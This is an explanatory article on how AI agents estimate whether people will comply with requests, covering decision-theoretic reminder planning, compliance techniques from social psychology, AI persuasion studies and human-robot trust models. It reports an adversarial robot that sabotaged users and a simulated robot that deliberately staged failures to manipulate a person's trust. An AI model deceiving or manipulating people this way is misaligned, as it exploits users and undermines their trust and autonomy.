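# How AI agents model whether people will comply, and how they use such models to assist and persuade

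## What does it mean for an AI agent to model a person's compliance?

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal. Some agents can reach their goal only with a person's help. For example, a health app can recommend exercise, but the user has to do it, and a household robot with a weak grip needs someone to open a jar. Modelling compliance means giving such an agent an estimate of how likely a particular person is to do what it asks, which the agent then uses to choose its next action. Researchers in human-computer interaction, robotics, digital health and social psychology study parts of this problem, often under different names.

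For example, an older woman who lives alone might need to take a tablet between five and six in the evening. Her pillbox signals an agent on her phone when she opens it, and at any moment the agent can remind her, wait, explain why the dose matters, or call her daughter. The best choice depends on her, even though the tablet and the deadline stay the same. If she usually remembers by herself, a reminder at five is a nuisance. If she is on the phone at ten past, she will probably dismiss the reminder, so half past would be better. If she has decided to skip the tablet because it makes her dizzy, repeating the reminder won't help. An explanation might, and calling her daughter might help more, though the woman would lose some dignity.

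### Compliance, persuasion and manipulation

Compliance means doing what someone or something asks or advises, whether or not one's beliefs change. A woman who takes her pill only to stop her phone's reminder from buzzing has complied just as much as one who has become convinced she needs it. The term comes from social psychology, where *Social Influence* (Cialdini and Goldstein, 2004) defines it as acquiescence to a request. The request can be explicit, as when a charity collector asks for money at the door, or implicit, as in a political advertisement that praises a candidate without asking for a vote. In both cases the person recognises that someone wants a certain response.

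Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. It can succeed without compliance, since the woman may come to agree that the tablet matters and still forget it. Definitions differ on which cases to include. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) counts any attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviour, feelings or thoughts as persuasion, even if it fails, while Fogg's later book, *Persuasive Technology*, excludes coercion and deception. The wider definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether a given case is legitimate. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their judgement or exploiting a weakness, though scholars dispute the exact definition. On most accounts, an agent that falsely told the woman her doctor was watching the pillbox would be manipulating her.

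### What a single request is worth

The basic calculation has three terms. Let *p* be the compliance probability, the agent's estimate of the chance that she takes the tablet if it asks now. Let *B* be the benefit of a dose taken on time and *C* the cost of interrupting her. Then

value of asking = *p* × *B* − *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a timely dose is worth 10 points (*B*) and interrupting her while she reads loses 1 (*C*). If *p* is 0.7, the reminder is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. During a phone call, *p* might fall to 0.2 and *C* rise to 4, which makes the reminder worth −2, so the agent does better to wait until she hangs up. Rearranging the formula shows that a reminder is worthwhile only when *p* exceeds *C*/*B*, which is 0.1 while she reads and 0.4 while she talks.

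Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* gives a more general version of this threshold. It describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and decided whether to open the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. If wanted help brings a gain *g* and unwanted help does harm *h*, each compared with doing nothing, then acting and doing nothing have equal expected value when *p* × *g* = (1 − *p*) × *h*. The program should therefore act once *p* passes *h*/(*g* + *h*). Unwanted help does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the threshold is higher then. In the reminder example, *g* is *B* − *C* and *h* is *C*, which gives *C*/*B* again. LookOut could also ask what the user wanted. Asking does less harm than an unwanted action and less good than a wanted one, so it tends to be the best choice when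 *p* is neither high nor low.

Both cases use the same arithmetic, but Horvitz's probability is about what the user wants, while the reminder's is about what she will do. She may want to take the tablet and still not get up to take it.

The cost term *C*, like the probability, varies from person to person. Jimison and Pavel (2009), in *Patient-Specific Utilities for Optimizing Medication Reminders*, tested watches, phones, television prompts and beacons in a simulated home. Vibration annoyed people least, but a vibrating phone was also the least effective prompt. Interrupting a television programme worked best, and audible alarms annoyed people most. The study was small, and its main lesson is probably that each participant seemed to have their own stable preferences, so one setting for *C* will not fit everybody.

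The formula also overstates the agent's effect, because it includes doses she would have taken without the reminder. A more careful measure is uplift, the chance that she acts if the agent asks minus the chance that she would have acted unasked.

### From one request to a plan

An agent that makes many requests over an evening or a year needs a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Remind her at ten to six if the pillbox is still closed" is a policy. *Adaptive Cognitive Orthotics* (Rudary, Singh and Pollack, 2004) describes a program that learned such policies for people with impaired memory, whose daily plan might include six doses of medicine. The program lost 0.6 points for each reminder. It earned 1 point when an activity started on time and another when it ended on time, so a completed activity was worth 2.

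One simulated user forgot certain activities a quarter of the time. For these the program learned to hold back until the time window was about to close, and to remind only if the user had not yet acted. A little arithmetic shows why, if one ignores the links between activities:

- Reminding at the start of the window always works but always costs 0.6, for an average of 1.4.
- Never reminding earns 2 points three times out of four, for an average of 1.5.
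- Waiting, and reminding only if necessary, earns 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 1.85.

So the early reminder is the worst of the three, even though this user always obeys it. Rudary and colleagues tested only simulated users, who obeyed at once unless reminders came too close together. The experiment is evidence that a program can find a good policy if people behave like that, but not evidence that they do.

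Working out a policy in advance requires a model of what each action is likely to lead to, usually a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and its rewards. For the reminder, a state could consist of the time left, whether the pillbox is open, and the minutes since the last prompt. The actions are the four options. The compliance probability is one of the transition probabilities, the chance that a reminder at half past five turns "box closed" into "box open". The rewards are the 10 points for the dose and the penalties for interrupting. An MDP assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the model is wrong if recent nagging affects her response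 and the state leaves out the minutes since the last prompt.

A bandit is a simpler problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the result of its pick. For example, an agent might test three wordings of the reminder, one per evening. It learns whether tonight's wording worked, but not whether the other two would have. Unlike an MDP, a standard bandit can't represent the possibility that a brusque message tonight makes her less cooperative tomorrow.

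Both leave out the fact that the agent cannot see why the box is still closed. She may have forgotten or be unwilling. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which part of the state is hidden and the agent gets only indirect evidence about it. The agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden part of the state, and revises it as evidence comes in.

Suppose a forgetful user responds to a plain reminder 90% of the time and an unwilling one 10% of the time, and the agent starts out 75% confident that she has merely forgotten. Its compliance probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, as before. Now she ignores the reminder. A forgetful user would do that one time in ten and an unwilling user nine times in ten, so by Bayes' rule the belief that she has forgotten drops to

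(0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) = 0.25,

and the compliance probability for another plain reminder drops to 0.3. Suppose further that an explanation costs 3 points and works on a forgetful user 90% of the time and on an unwilling one half the time, while a call to the daughter costs 7 and works 95% of the time on either. The values then run as follows.

| Option | At the start | After one ignored reminder | After two |
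|---|---|---|---|
| Remind again (cost 1) | **6.0** | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Explain (cost 3) | 5.0 | **3.0** | 2.1 |
| Call the daughter (cost 7) | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |

The best move shifts from reminding to explaining to calling, although only the agent's belief has changed. The table covers only one move ahead. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, find the same limitation in Horvitz's method, which they call myopic. A full POMDP solution would give the first reminder a somewhat higher value, because her response helps the agent tell forgetting from unwillingness. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the framework does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information.

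Designers differ in what they treat as hidden. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues treat compliance itself as hidden. Their robot carries a table with a person and keeps a belief about how likely that person is to switch to the robot's way of turning the table when told to. A separate number represents the chance that the person switches after only seeing the robot move. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), the hidden state is the person's trust, low or high, and the robot uses it to decide whether to request assistance. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) has no explicit belief. Instead, a neural network compresses the task's history into a list of numbers that plays the same role. The designer doesn't have to specify the probabilities by hand, but the list is harder to inspect than an explicit belief such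 as "75% forgetful".

The table's assumption that explaining helps may be wrong. In a study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, a robot told participants that it thought it knew the best way to do the task. Many doubted that it was telling the truth, and the statement did not have the good effect that direct commands had.

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants and intends, which a compliance probability alone does not capture. The woman may leave the box closed because she believes she has already taken the tablet, or because she believes her doctor has stopped the prescription. The same low *p* could describe both evenings, but the useful message is different in each. Gori and colleagues show how an agent can use a model of how people with different intentions act to infer which intention best explains what it has just seen. They also warn that treating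 the user as part of the environment has drawbacks. Users adjust to the assistant, so the behaviour the agent is learning may keep changing, and the agent may attribute good results to its own actions when the user produced them.

### How the field developed

At the 1997 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, a group of participants named the study of computers as persuaders "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies". Fogg's paper the following year gave definitions and examples, including an exercise monitor that sounds an alarm when the wearer's heart rate leaves a chosen range. This early work did not involve planning. Planning methods came from operations research, through work such as that of Kaelbling and colleagues, and were brought into everyday assistance through LookOut in 1999 and then a 2004 reminder program meant to replace the handwritten rules of an existing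 system, Autominder.

Language models have since changed how an agent estimates compliance and what it can do with the estimate. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes MICoBot, a household robot tested with 18 people. A language model uses the conversation so far to estimate the chance that the person will agree to help. The planner divides the expected effort of the person's step by that chance, so a thirty-second step counts as a minute when the chance is one half, before a further factor that reflects the higher value of human time. If asking for help is still the better option, the language model writes the request. MICoBot can negotiate with the person, whereas Autominder's reminders only prompted people about an activity.

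### Who builds such agents, and whose benefit counts

Health apps are the most natural use of these models. In *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, Nofshin (2025) works on small, readable models of why people fall short of their long-term goals, so that an agent can adapt to someone before they lose interest and quit. *Quick Question* (2020) describes a phone agent that decides whether to send a question or stay silent. The agent gets a positive reward when the user answers and a negative one when the user dismisses the question. Compliance is also uncertain for advisory software, when professionals are free to ignore its recommendations, and for sales or campaign chatbots. Yu and colleagues mention existing dialogue systems that try to persuade users to give to charity.

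The estimate does not depend on whose purpose it serves. Fogg reasoned that machines have no intentions of their own and inherit them from the people who make, distribute or use them. The woman may have installed the reminder, her daughter may have given it to her, or a pharmacy chain may have built it to sell refills. All three versions could use the same *p*, but they differ in *B* and *C*. For the pharmacy, *B* might be the profit on a packet of tablets, and *C* only the risk that she deletes the app.

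Gori and colleagues define assistance as behaviour intended to maximise the user's own reward. This standard is hard to meet because the agent usually cannot observe that reward and has to use a measurable substitute. In *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the app receives a reward of +1 when the user acts after a prompt and −1 when the user does not, even if the user intended to act but was interrupted by an urgent phone call. This substitute is reasonable as long as the exercise is good for the user, but it might not be reasonable in the medicine example. If the dizziness is a serious side effect, the dose could do her more harm than good, and prompting her would then be worse the more likely she is to comply.

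## What makes people say yes to a request, and does it matter that a machine is asking?

The reminder example assumed a compliance probability of 0.7. A designer who needs a starting value based on data can use about sixty years of social psychology experiments. In most of them, a stranger asks people for something and the researcher counts how many agree. Nearly all used human requesters who approached each person only once or twice, so the results may not apply to a machine that asks every evening.

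### A small request first

The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a request so small that hardly anyone refuses, then follows it with a larger one. For *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Freedman and Fraser had a caller phone women in Palo Alto, California, and ask a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later the caller asked each woman whether five or six men could spend two hours going through her house to list every product in it. About 53% of the women who had answered the soap questions agreed, against 22% of those who heard only the large request. In a second experiment, the researchers asked people to display a tiny safe-driving sign. Two weeks later a different person asked to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn, and 76% agreed, against 17% of people who were asked only about the large sign.

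The usual explanation is self-perception, meaning that people notice themselves helping and conclude that they are helpful. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, tested this by paying some participants a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. The paid signers were less likely than the unpaid ones to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later fewer of them agreed to work on a canned food drive. Refusing a request seems to affect self-perception too. In *To comply or not comply* (1975), Snyder and Cunningham first asked people by telephone to answer either eight questions, which almost anyone would do, or fifty, which almost nobody would. When a different organisation then asked for thirty answers, people who had agreed to the first request were more willing than people who hadn't been asked before, and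 people who had refused were less willing.

Self-perception is probably only part of the explanation. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies six processes that the first request can trigger, including commitment, conformity and a resistance to pressure that can make people less likely to agree.

The effect across many studies is much smaller than in the original. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between using the technique and getting agreement at 0.17, even under optimal conditions. If the two groups are equal in size and half of all participants agree, that correlation means 58.5% agree with the technique and 41.5% without it. For equal groups with an overall agreement rate of *m* and a correlation of *r*, the gap is 2*r*√(*m*(1 − *m*)), so it narrows when agreement is rare. By the same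 conversion, the soap experiment had a correlation of about 0.32, nearly twice the later average.

*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication of the 1966 experiment, run in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. Making a small request first increased compliance in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and by 2013 the effect was insignificant in both countries. Compliance also fell over the decade. A designer who used the 1966 rates as a prior would therefore greatly overestimate compliance.

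The foot-in-the-door technique can fail under conditions that may apply to AI agents. Dillard and colleagues found that it needs a prosocial topic. A charity chatbot could meet that condition, and perhaps a robot that needs help, but it is doubtful that a reminder for a woman to take her own tablet would. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied who made the second request and when. The small request raised agreement in every condition except the one in which the same person followed up immediately. A reminder app is always the same requester, so it recreates that condition if it asks the woman to tap "I'm at home" and then immediately asks her to take the tablet. An app that gives points for small steps might also have the problem that Burger and Caldwell found when they paid people a dollar.

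### A large request first

The door-in-the-face technique starts with a large request and follows it with a smaller one after the person refuses. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975) sent assistants to ask students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Of the students who heard only this request, 17% agreed. The assistants first asked other students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre two hours a week for at least two years. After refusing, 50% of these students agreed to the zoo trip. A third group heard about both options and could choose either, and 25% of them chose the zoo. Hearing about the larger request therefore doesn't seem to be enough to explain the increase.

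Cialdini and colleagues attributed this effect to reciprocity. The requester appears to make a concession by asking for less, and the person who refused feels obliged to make one in return. A second experiment supported this account. When a different person, who had conceded nothing, made the smaller request, only about a tenth of students agreed, compared with about a third of those who heard the smaller request alone. The same reasoning would explain why, in Snyder and Cunningham's experiment, refusing a long survey made people less willing to help another organisation.

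The technique has held up better than the foot in the door. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the zoo experiment with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus. In *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Genschow writes that the results followed almost exactly the same pattern as in 1975. This is a single replication, and FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a register of replications, lists no other.

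The average effect is again modest, and smaller for what people do than for what they say. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) reports a correlation of 0.126 for verbal compliance (saying yes) and an insignificant 0.052 for behavioural compliance (following through). *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), which draws on more studies, reports 0.14 and 0.08, both significant. The behavioural effects have grown over time, while the verbal ones have not changed. By the earlier conversion, a correlation of 0.08 is a gap of at most eight percentage points.

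An agent that records a tap on "OK" as success is therefore measuring the wrong thing, because the woman can tap "OK" to quiet the phone and leave the pillbox closed. The probability that she complies is the chance that she agrees multiplied by the chance that she acts once she has agreed, plus the chance that she acts without agreeing. A technique could make her more likely to agree and barely change the probability that she complies.

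The technique also complicates what an agent should learn from a refusal. In the earlier example, one ignored reminder cut the probability of compliance with another plain reminder from 0.7 to 0.3. But Cialdini's students were three times as likely to agree to a small favour just after refusing a large one. The results are compatible because the second favour was smaller and the same person asked for it straight away. Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works only when the delay is brief. To tell these situations apart, an agent would need to record not only the refusal but also the size of the request, who made it and how long ago.

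### Pressure and recognised tactics

Reactance is the resistance people feel when someone seems to be taking a choice away from them. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), Brehm proposed that people who feel a freedom is under threat are motivated to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what the other person wants. In *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance* (2000), Guéguen and Pascual tested whether people comply more when reminded that they can refuse. Their assistant asked passers-by in France for bus money, and 10% gave some. When the assistant added that they were free to accept or refuse, 47.5% did. As with the other techniques, later studies found a smaller effect. Carpenter (2013) pooled 42 of them and found a correlation of 0.13 between the reminder and compliance.

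Reactance means that uplift can be negative. If the woman has a 60% chance of taking her tablet unprompted and a sharp third reminder lowers that to 50%, the reminder has done harm, even though the agent sees her comply half the time. The reminder table in the previous section can't represent this, because there each ignored prompt changed only what the agent believed about her. Under reactance, the prompt also changes her willingness.

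Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argue that everyone learns about sales tactics and uses that knowledge to interpret and cope with attempts at influence. A shopper who recognises a compliment as part of a sales pitch may discount it or think less of the salesperson. Recognising a tactic takes some attention, and Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, found that people with other things on their mind were less likely to suspect a flattering salesperson's motives.

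This makes a tactic's early success a poor guide to its later success. Suppose a fitness app proposes an hour's run every morning and then "settles" for a ten-minute walk. The concession may work in the first week, but by the third the user has probably noticed that the hour was never a serious proposal, so the agent's first-week estimate of how likely the user is to agree is now too high. An agent that timed its requests only to maximize agreement might also get the most agreement when people are distracted, for reasons its designers wouldn't like.

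### Requesters expect too many refusals

People tend to underestimate how often others will agree to a request, so intuition is a poor substitute for data on compliance. In *If you need help, just ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) had participants predict how many strangers they would have to approach to get a favour, and then sent them out to ask. To collect five completed questionnaires, participants expected to approach about twenty people but needed only about ten. Bohns (formerly Lake) later reviewed a series of such studies in *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (2016), covering requests to more than 14,000 strangers, and found that requesters underestimated compliance by 48% on average.

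A designer who guesses the compliance probability might enter about 0.3 when the true value is 0.6. With an asking threshold of 0.4, as in the phone-call example, the agent would then stay silent when it should ask. It would also have trouble discovering the mistake, because it gets no replies to requests it doesn't make.

Whether the designer should raise the estimate depends on why people agree. Bohns argues that requesters underestimate agreement because they overlook how awkward it is to refuse someone face to face. Zhao and Epley, in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*, put more weight on people's tendency to assume that others act from self-interest, and so to underrate how much others want to help. Both explanations fit a stranger with a clipboard better than a notification on a phone. Dismissing a reminder isn't awkward, and complying with it doesn't help the phone. People who email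 strangers make the opposite error and overestimate agreement, because they don't realise how untrustworthy their message looks. A designer who raised every estimate because of the face-to-face studies could easily overshoot.

Bohns, Newark and Xu found in *How (we think) money affects compliance with our requests* that people underestimate how likely others are to comply with their requests, but by less when they offer money. A designer's guesses about whether people will agree to a paid task may therefore need less correction than guesses about a favour.

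Requesters make a related mistake after a refusal. Newark, Flynn and Bohns (2014), in *Once bitten, twice shy*, found that help-seekers treat a "no" as a sign that the other person is unhelpful, and so expect another. People who have refused once are more willing to help than the help-seekers expect, because turning someone down twice is uncomfortable. The Bayesian agent in the earlier example makes a similar inference when it treats an ignored reminder as evidence about what kind of person the woman is. That inference may be right for a phone, where she can ignore a second prompt without discomfort, but wrong for a robot standing in her kitchen, which she may find harder to refuse twice.

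### When the requester is a machine

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that separate the effect of a machine's words from the effect of knowing that a machine wrote them. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. In both groups, a language model wrote the replies and was instructed to move the person towards the opposite of their starting view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI were persuaded more. They also argued less, expressing less open disagreement, using fewer words such as "but" and "however", and giving fewer reasons for their own position.

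Tomaino suggests that people see little point in arguing with an AI because they think they can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as less persuadable than people, and many described its position as hard-coded or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion. Arguing back strengthens people's views by making them come up with reasons for what they already think, so people who don't argue lose that protection against persuasion.

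Three further tests support this account. The AI's advantage shrank when Tomaino and a co-author told participants that the AI could be persuaded, when they gave participants the explicit goal of persuading their partner, and when participants received a message they couldn't answer. The last result is the most useful for designers, because reminders are usually one-way messages. On this evidence, an AI label should help a coaching chatbot more than a push notification.

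A second explanation draws on persuasion knowledge. Stanford University (2025) summarises work by Tormala and Lu, who found that people are more receptive to opposing messages when they believe an AI wrote them. People consider AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. If this explains the effect, the advantage may not last once people learn that companies build chatbots to sell things.

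Other researchers found no such advantage. The study discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind* tested fact-based conversations and found that the AI label neither helped nor hurt, but participants changed their beliefs more when they thought the AI was a human expert. The results may differ because the teams chose different comparisons. Tomaino's supposed human was another participant, with no special claim to be right. An AI could well be more persuasive than an opinionated stranger but less persuasive than a doctor.

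All of these studies measured opinions, and it is easier to agree that morning exercise is good than to get up at six and do it. Robot experiments come closer to measuring compliance, because the robot asks people to do something. Some findings about requests between people also hold when a robot is asking. In *The Role of Reciprocity in Verbally Persuasive Robots* (2016), Lee and Liang had participants play a trivia game with a robot that either helped them or gave wrong answers. The robot then asked them to spend fifteen minutes on a dull pattern-recognition task. About 60% of those it had helped agreed, compared with 33% of those it had given wrong answers. How warm, competent or trustworthy people found the robot did not predict whether they complied, so designers can't safely infer compliance from a satisfaction survey.

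Authority carries over less well from people to machines. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot told participants to keep renaming computer files, and pressed them to continue when they objected. When the human was in charge, 86% kept going for the full eighty minutes, compared with 46% for the robot. A large share still obeyed the robot, though the study had only 27 participants.

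In *Persuasive Robots Should Avoid Authority*, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) introduced a humanoid robot called Pepper either as the experimenter in charge or as a peer there to help. The robot offered suggestions during attention and memory tasks, and it was more persuasive as a peer. The study had only 32 participants, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits what is known about reactance. Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2011) gave people advice on saving energy with a washing machine, either as plain text or alongside a picture or film of a robot. People felt more reactance when they could see the robot, apparently because its advice then felt more like someone telling them what to do.

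These results do not necessarily conflict with the table-carrying study by Nikolaidis and colleagues, in which direct commands from a robot worked well. Those commands concerned the next move in a shared task and did not give the robot any rank over the person. The robot's claim to know best, which is closer to Saunderson and Nejat's robot in charge, worked poorly. A designer could reasonably start with a higher compliance probability for "turn the table clockwise" than for "I know the best way to do this". The evidence so far comes from short laboratory sessions with robots that most participants had never encountered. Disclosure outside the laboratory, such as a sales caller admitting to being an AI, may have quite different effects.

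### From averages to one person

An experiment of this kind usually puts each person in a single condition and records a single answer, so it can show that a technique raised agreement by 12 points across a group, but not how it affected any one person. The technique might have made everyone 12 points more likely to agree. It might also have made most people less likely to agree, if 60% of the group became 10 points less likely and the other 40% became 45 points more likely (0.4 × 45 − 0.6 × 10 = 12).

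There is some evidence for this kind of variation. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked students to sign a letter supporting aid for the homeless and phoned them a few days later about a food drive. The first request made students more likely to agree to the second if they had a clear and stable sense of who they were, but not if they lacked one. A phone app is unlikely to have this information about its users.

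Dolinski (2009) questions whether self-perception can explain the foot-in-the-door effect, because people deal with several requests in an ordinary day and one small "yes" should not stand out from the others. When an agent prompts someone daily, the effect of any single prompt is even harder to isolate, and people also tend to respond less to a repeated prompt as they habituate to it.

The agent could ignore the averages and learn from the woman herself. After 25 evenings of reminders, it can estimate how often she complies to within about 20 percentage points. Finding out whether a particular technique works on her takes far longer. Suppose the technique raises her chance of complying by 15 points, from 42.5% to 57.5%, and the agent uses it on alternate evenings. It would need about 350 evenings, by the standard sample-size formula, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.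 By then her prescription, her routine and her patience with the phone may have changed.

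## How does an agent estimate whether a particular person will comply?

The simplest estimator counts how often the woman takes her tablet after a reminder. A raw percentage is useless at first, because after one evening it can only be 0% or 100%. The agent can instead keep a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over compliance rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The agent adds 1 to *a* each time she complies and 1 to *b* each time she doesn't.

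A Beta(1,1) prior treats all compliance rates as equally likely. If an agent starts there and the person complies with two of six reminders, its estimate becomes Beta(3,5), with a mean of 3/8 = 0.375. Another agent might start at Beta(8,2), as if it had already seen eight acceptances and two refusals. After the same six reminders, its estimate becomes Beta(10,6), with a mean of 0.625. If both agents ask only when the mean is above 0.4, the first would now stay silent and the second would ask.

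The starting distribution, or prior, matters most with a new user, because the agent has to decide whether to ask before it has any answers. Its influence fades as the user responds to more reminders. Once the user had accepted 20 of 60 reminders, the two agents' estimates would be 0.34 and 0.40. A confident prior based on how similar people responded is useful, but one that reflects a designer's optimism is harmful.

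The same counter can estimate a person's adherence level, which is the share of an adviser's recommendations that the person follows. The basic version treats all requests alike and gives last year's answers as much weight as yesterday's.

### A robot that plans around the estimate

In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) built a planner called Bayes-POMCP that uses this kind of updating. They tested it in a computer game in which a person steers a robot across a frozen lake, an eight-by-eight grid with holes and slippery squares. The person judges which squares are slippery with 90% accuracy in clear areas but only 40% in fog, while the robot is 75% accurate everywhere. When the person picks a move, the robot can carry it out, block it, or make a different move. The person can then go along with the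 robot, or oppose it by repeating the move or by using a sensor, which carries a penalty.

The team starts with 80 points. It loses 1 for each step, 10 for each fall and 2 for each use of the sensor, and gains 30 for reaching the goal. A team that reaches the goal in 20 steps, falls once and uses the sensor twice scores 80 − 20 − 10 − 4 + 30 = 76.

Bayes-POMCP treats the game as a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the person's tendency to comply. Each turn runs as follows:

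1. The person chooses a move.
2. The robot consults its belief, a collection of "particles", each of which is a Beta distribution over the person's compliance rate. For a new person, every particle starts at Beta(1,1).
3. The robot simulates 100 ways the game could continue. In each one it draws a particle, uses it to decide whether the simulated person accepts an intervention, updates the particle after the simulated reply, and adds up the points. A search tree stores the average result of each robot action.
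4. The robot takes the action with the best average.
5. The person's next move shows whether they complied. The robot updates its belief and deletes the branches of the tree that didn't happen.

The simulated replies matter because blocking a move helps only if the person then picks a better one. Taking control works immediately, even if the person disagrees. In tests with simulated users on eight-by-eight maps, Bayes-POMCP averaged about 80 points and took 0.8 seconds per move. When the same search used random replies instead of the compliance model, it averaged 35 points, even with 500 simulated continuations, which took about as long per move.

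In the first of two studies with people, Natarajan and colleagues recruited 30 participants and analysed data from 29. A fixed rule decided when the robot stepped in, and only the style of intervention varied. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most participants ranked that style last. They preferred a robot that blocked the move and explained why, although the explanations did not improve scores. A designer who considered only scores would therefore choose a robot that people might soon switch off.

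The second study recruited 28 people, 25 of whom were included in the analysis. Participants played two rounds with each of Bayes-POMCP, the fixed rule, and an adversarial version of Bayes-POMCP. Teams scored highest with Bayes-POMCP, and 68% of participants liked it best, compared with 20% for the fixed rule. The other 12% didn't answer.

The adversarial robot used the same model of compliance but planned to minimise the score, and it kept people from reaching the goal. Everyone who answered the preference question ranked this robot last. People evidently noticed that something was wrong, but a robot that lowered their score by only a few points a round might have been harder to spot.

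The second study doesn't show how much the compliance model contributed. The fixed rule planned only one step ahead, so the adaptive robot may have done better partly because it planned further ahead. Only the simulations compared the same search with and without a model of the person. Natarajan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested university students in a simple grid world, that two rounds are too few to show much about long-term use, and that the planner needs a simulator of its surroundings, which may not be available for a real task. They reported that two of their four main tests had too few participants for much confidence. In a revised version, they redid the statistics and the main results held, but the adaptive robot's likeability ratings were no longer significantly higher than the fixed rule's.

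### Trust as the hidden state

If a compliance counter has only recorded the woman accepting reminders, it has no basis for predicting whether she would let a robot carry her best glasses. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem by treating trust as the hidden state, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the paper, a robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. Letting the robot continue is a form of compliance, though the robot doesn't ask in words.

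In the model, whether a person leaves the robot alone depends on the points at stake and on how likely they think the robot is to succeed, which is determined by their trust. Moving a bottle successfully earns 1 point and dropping it loses none, while moving the glass earns 3 and dropping it loses 9. Someone who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of success with either object therefore expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 points from leaving it alone with a bottle, and 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 9 = −3 with the glass. The model converts these values into probabilities with an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*), which gives a 62% chance of leaving the robot alone with the bottle and a 5% chance with the glass. Successes raise trust and failures lower it, by amounts that Chen and colleagues estimated from 222 people online.

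The robot that planned with this model moved the bottles first and left the glass until trust had risen. A comparison robot, which ignored trust, reached for the glass first because it was worth the most. In an online experiment with 201 participants, people stepped in to save the glass 31% less often when the robot built trust first. In an experiment with 20 people and a real robot arm, they stepped in 71% less often. The robot never dropped anything in these experiments, so more trust was always better.

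Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would break the glass nine times in ten. In the best plan, the robot first reached for the can to see whether the person would intervene. If they didn't, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that they would trust it less and take the glass themselves. This plan scored better than one that maximised trust, but only with simulated people. Chen and colleagues also assumed that people don't expect the robot to deceive them, but a person who found out about the staged failures might start to expect it.

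Estimating a person's trust lets a robot apply evidence from one task to another, but it may not improve its predictions much. Chen and colleagues' trust model fitted their data only slightly better than a model without trust (a log-likelihood of −153.4 against −156.4), even though it had more parameters. In Lee and Liang's trivia-game experiment, how trustworthy people found a robot did not predict whether they would do it a favour. Trust is probably more relevant when someone has to let a robot do something risky than when the robot needs help.

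*Simulation Evidence of Trust Calibration* (Herse, Vitale and Williams, 2023) models a person's trust in a program that gives advice on a diagnostic task as one of three levels. Herse and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities by counting events in earlier participants' records, and they recommend starting every count at 1, as Beta(1,1) does. In simulation, the program did best when it used its estimate of trust to decide whether to show a disclaimer or ask for more information. Using these features at random was worse than never using them.

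### Learning from other people's records

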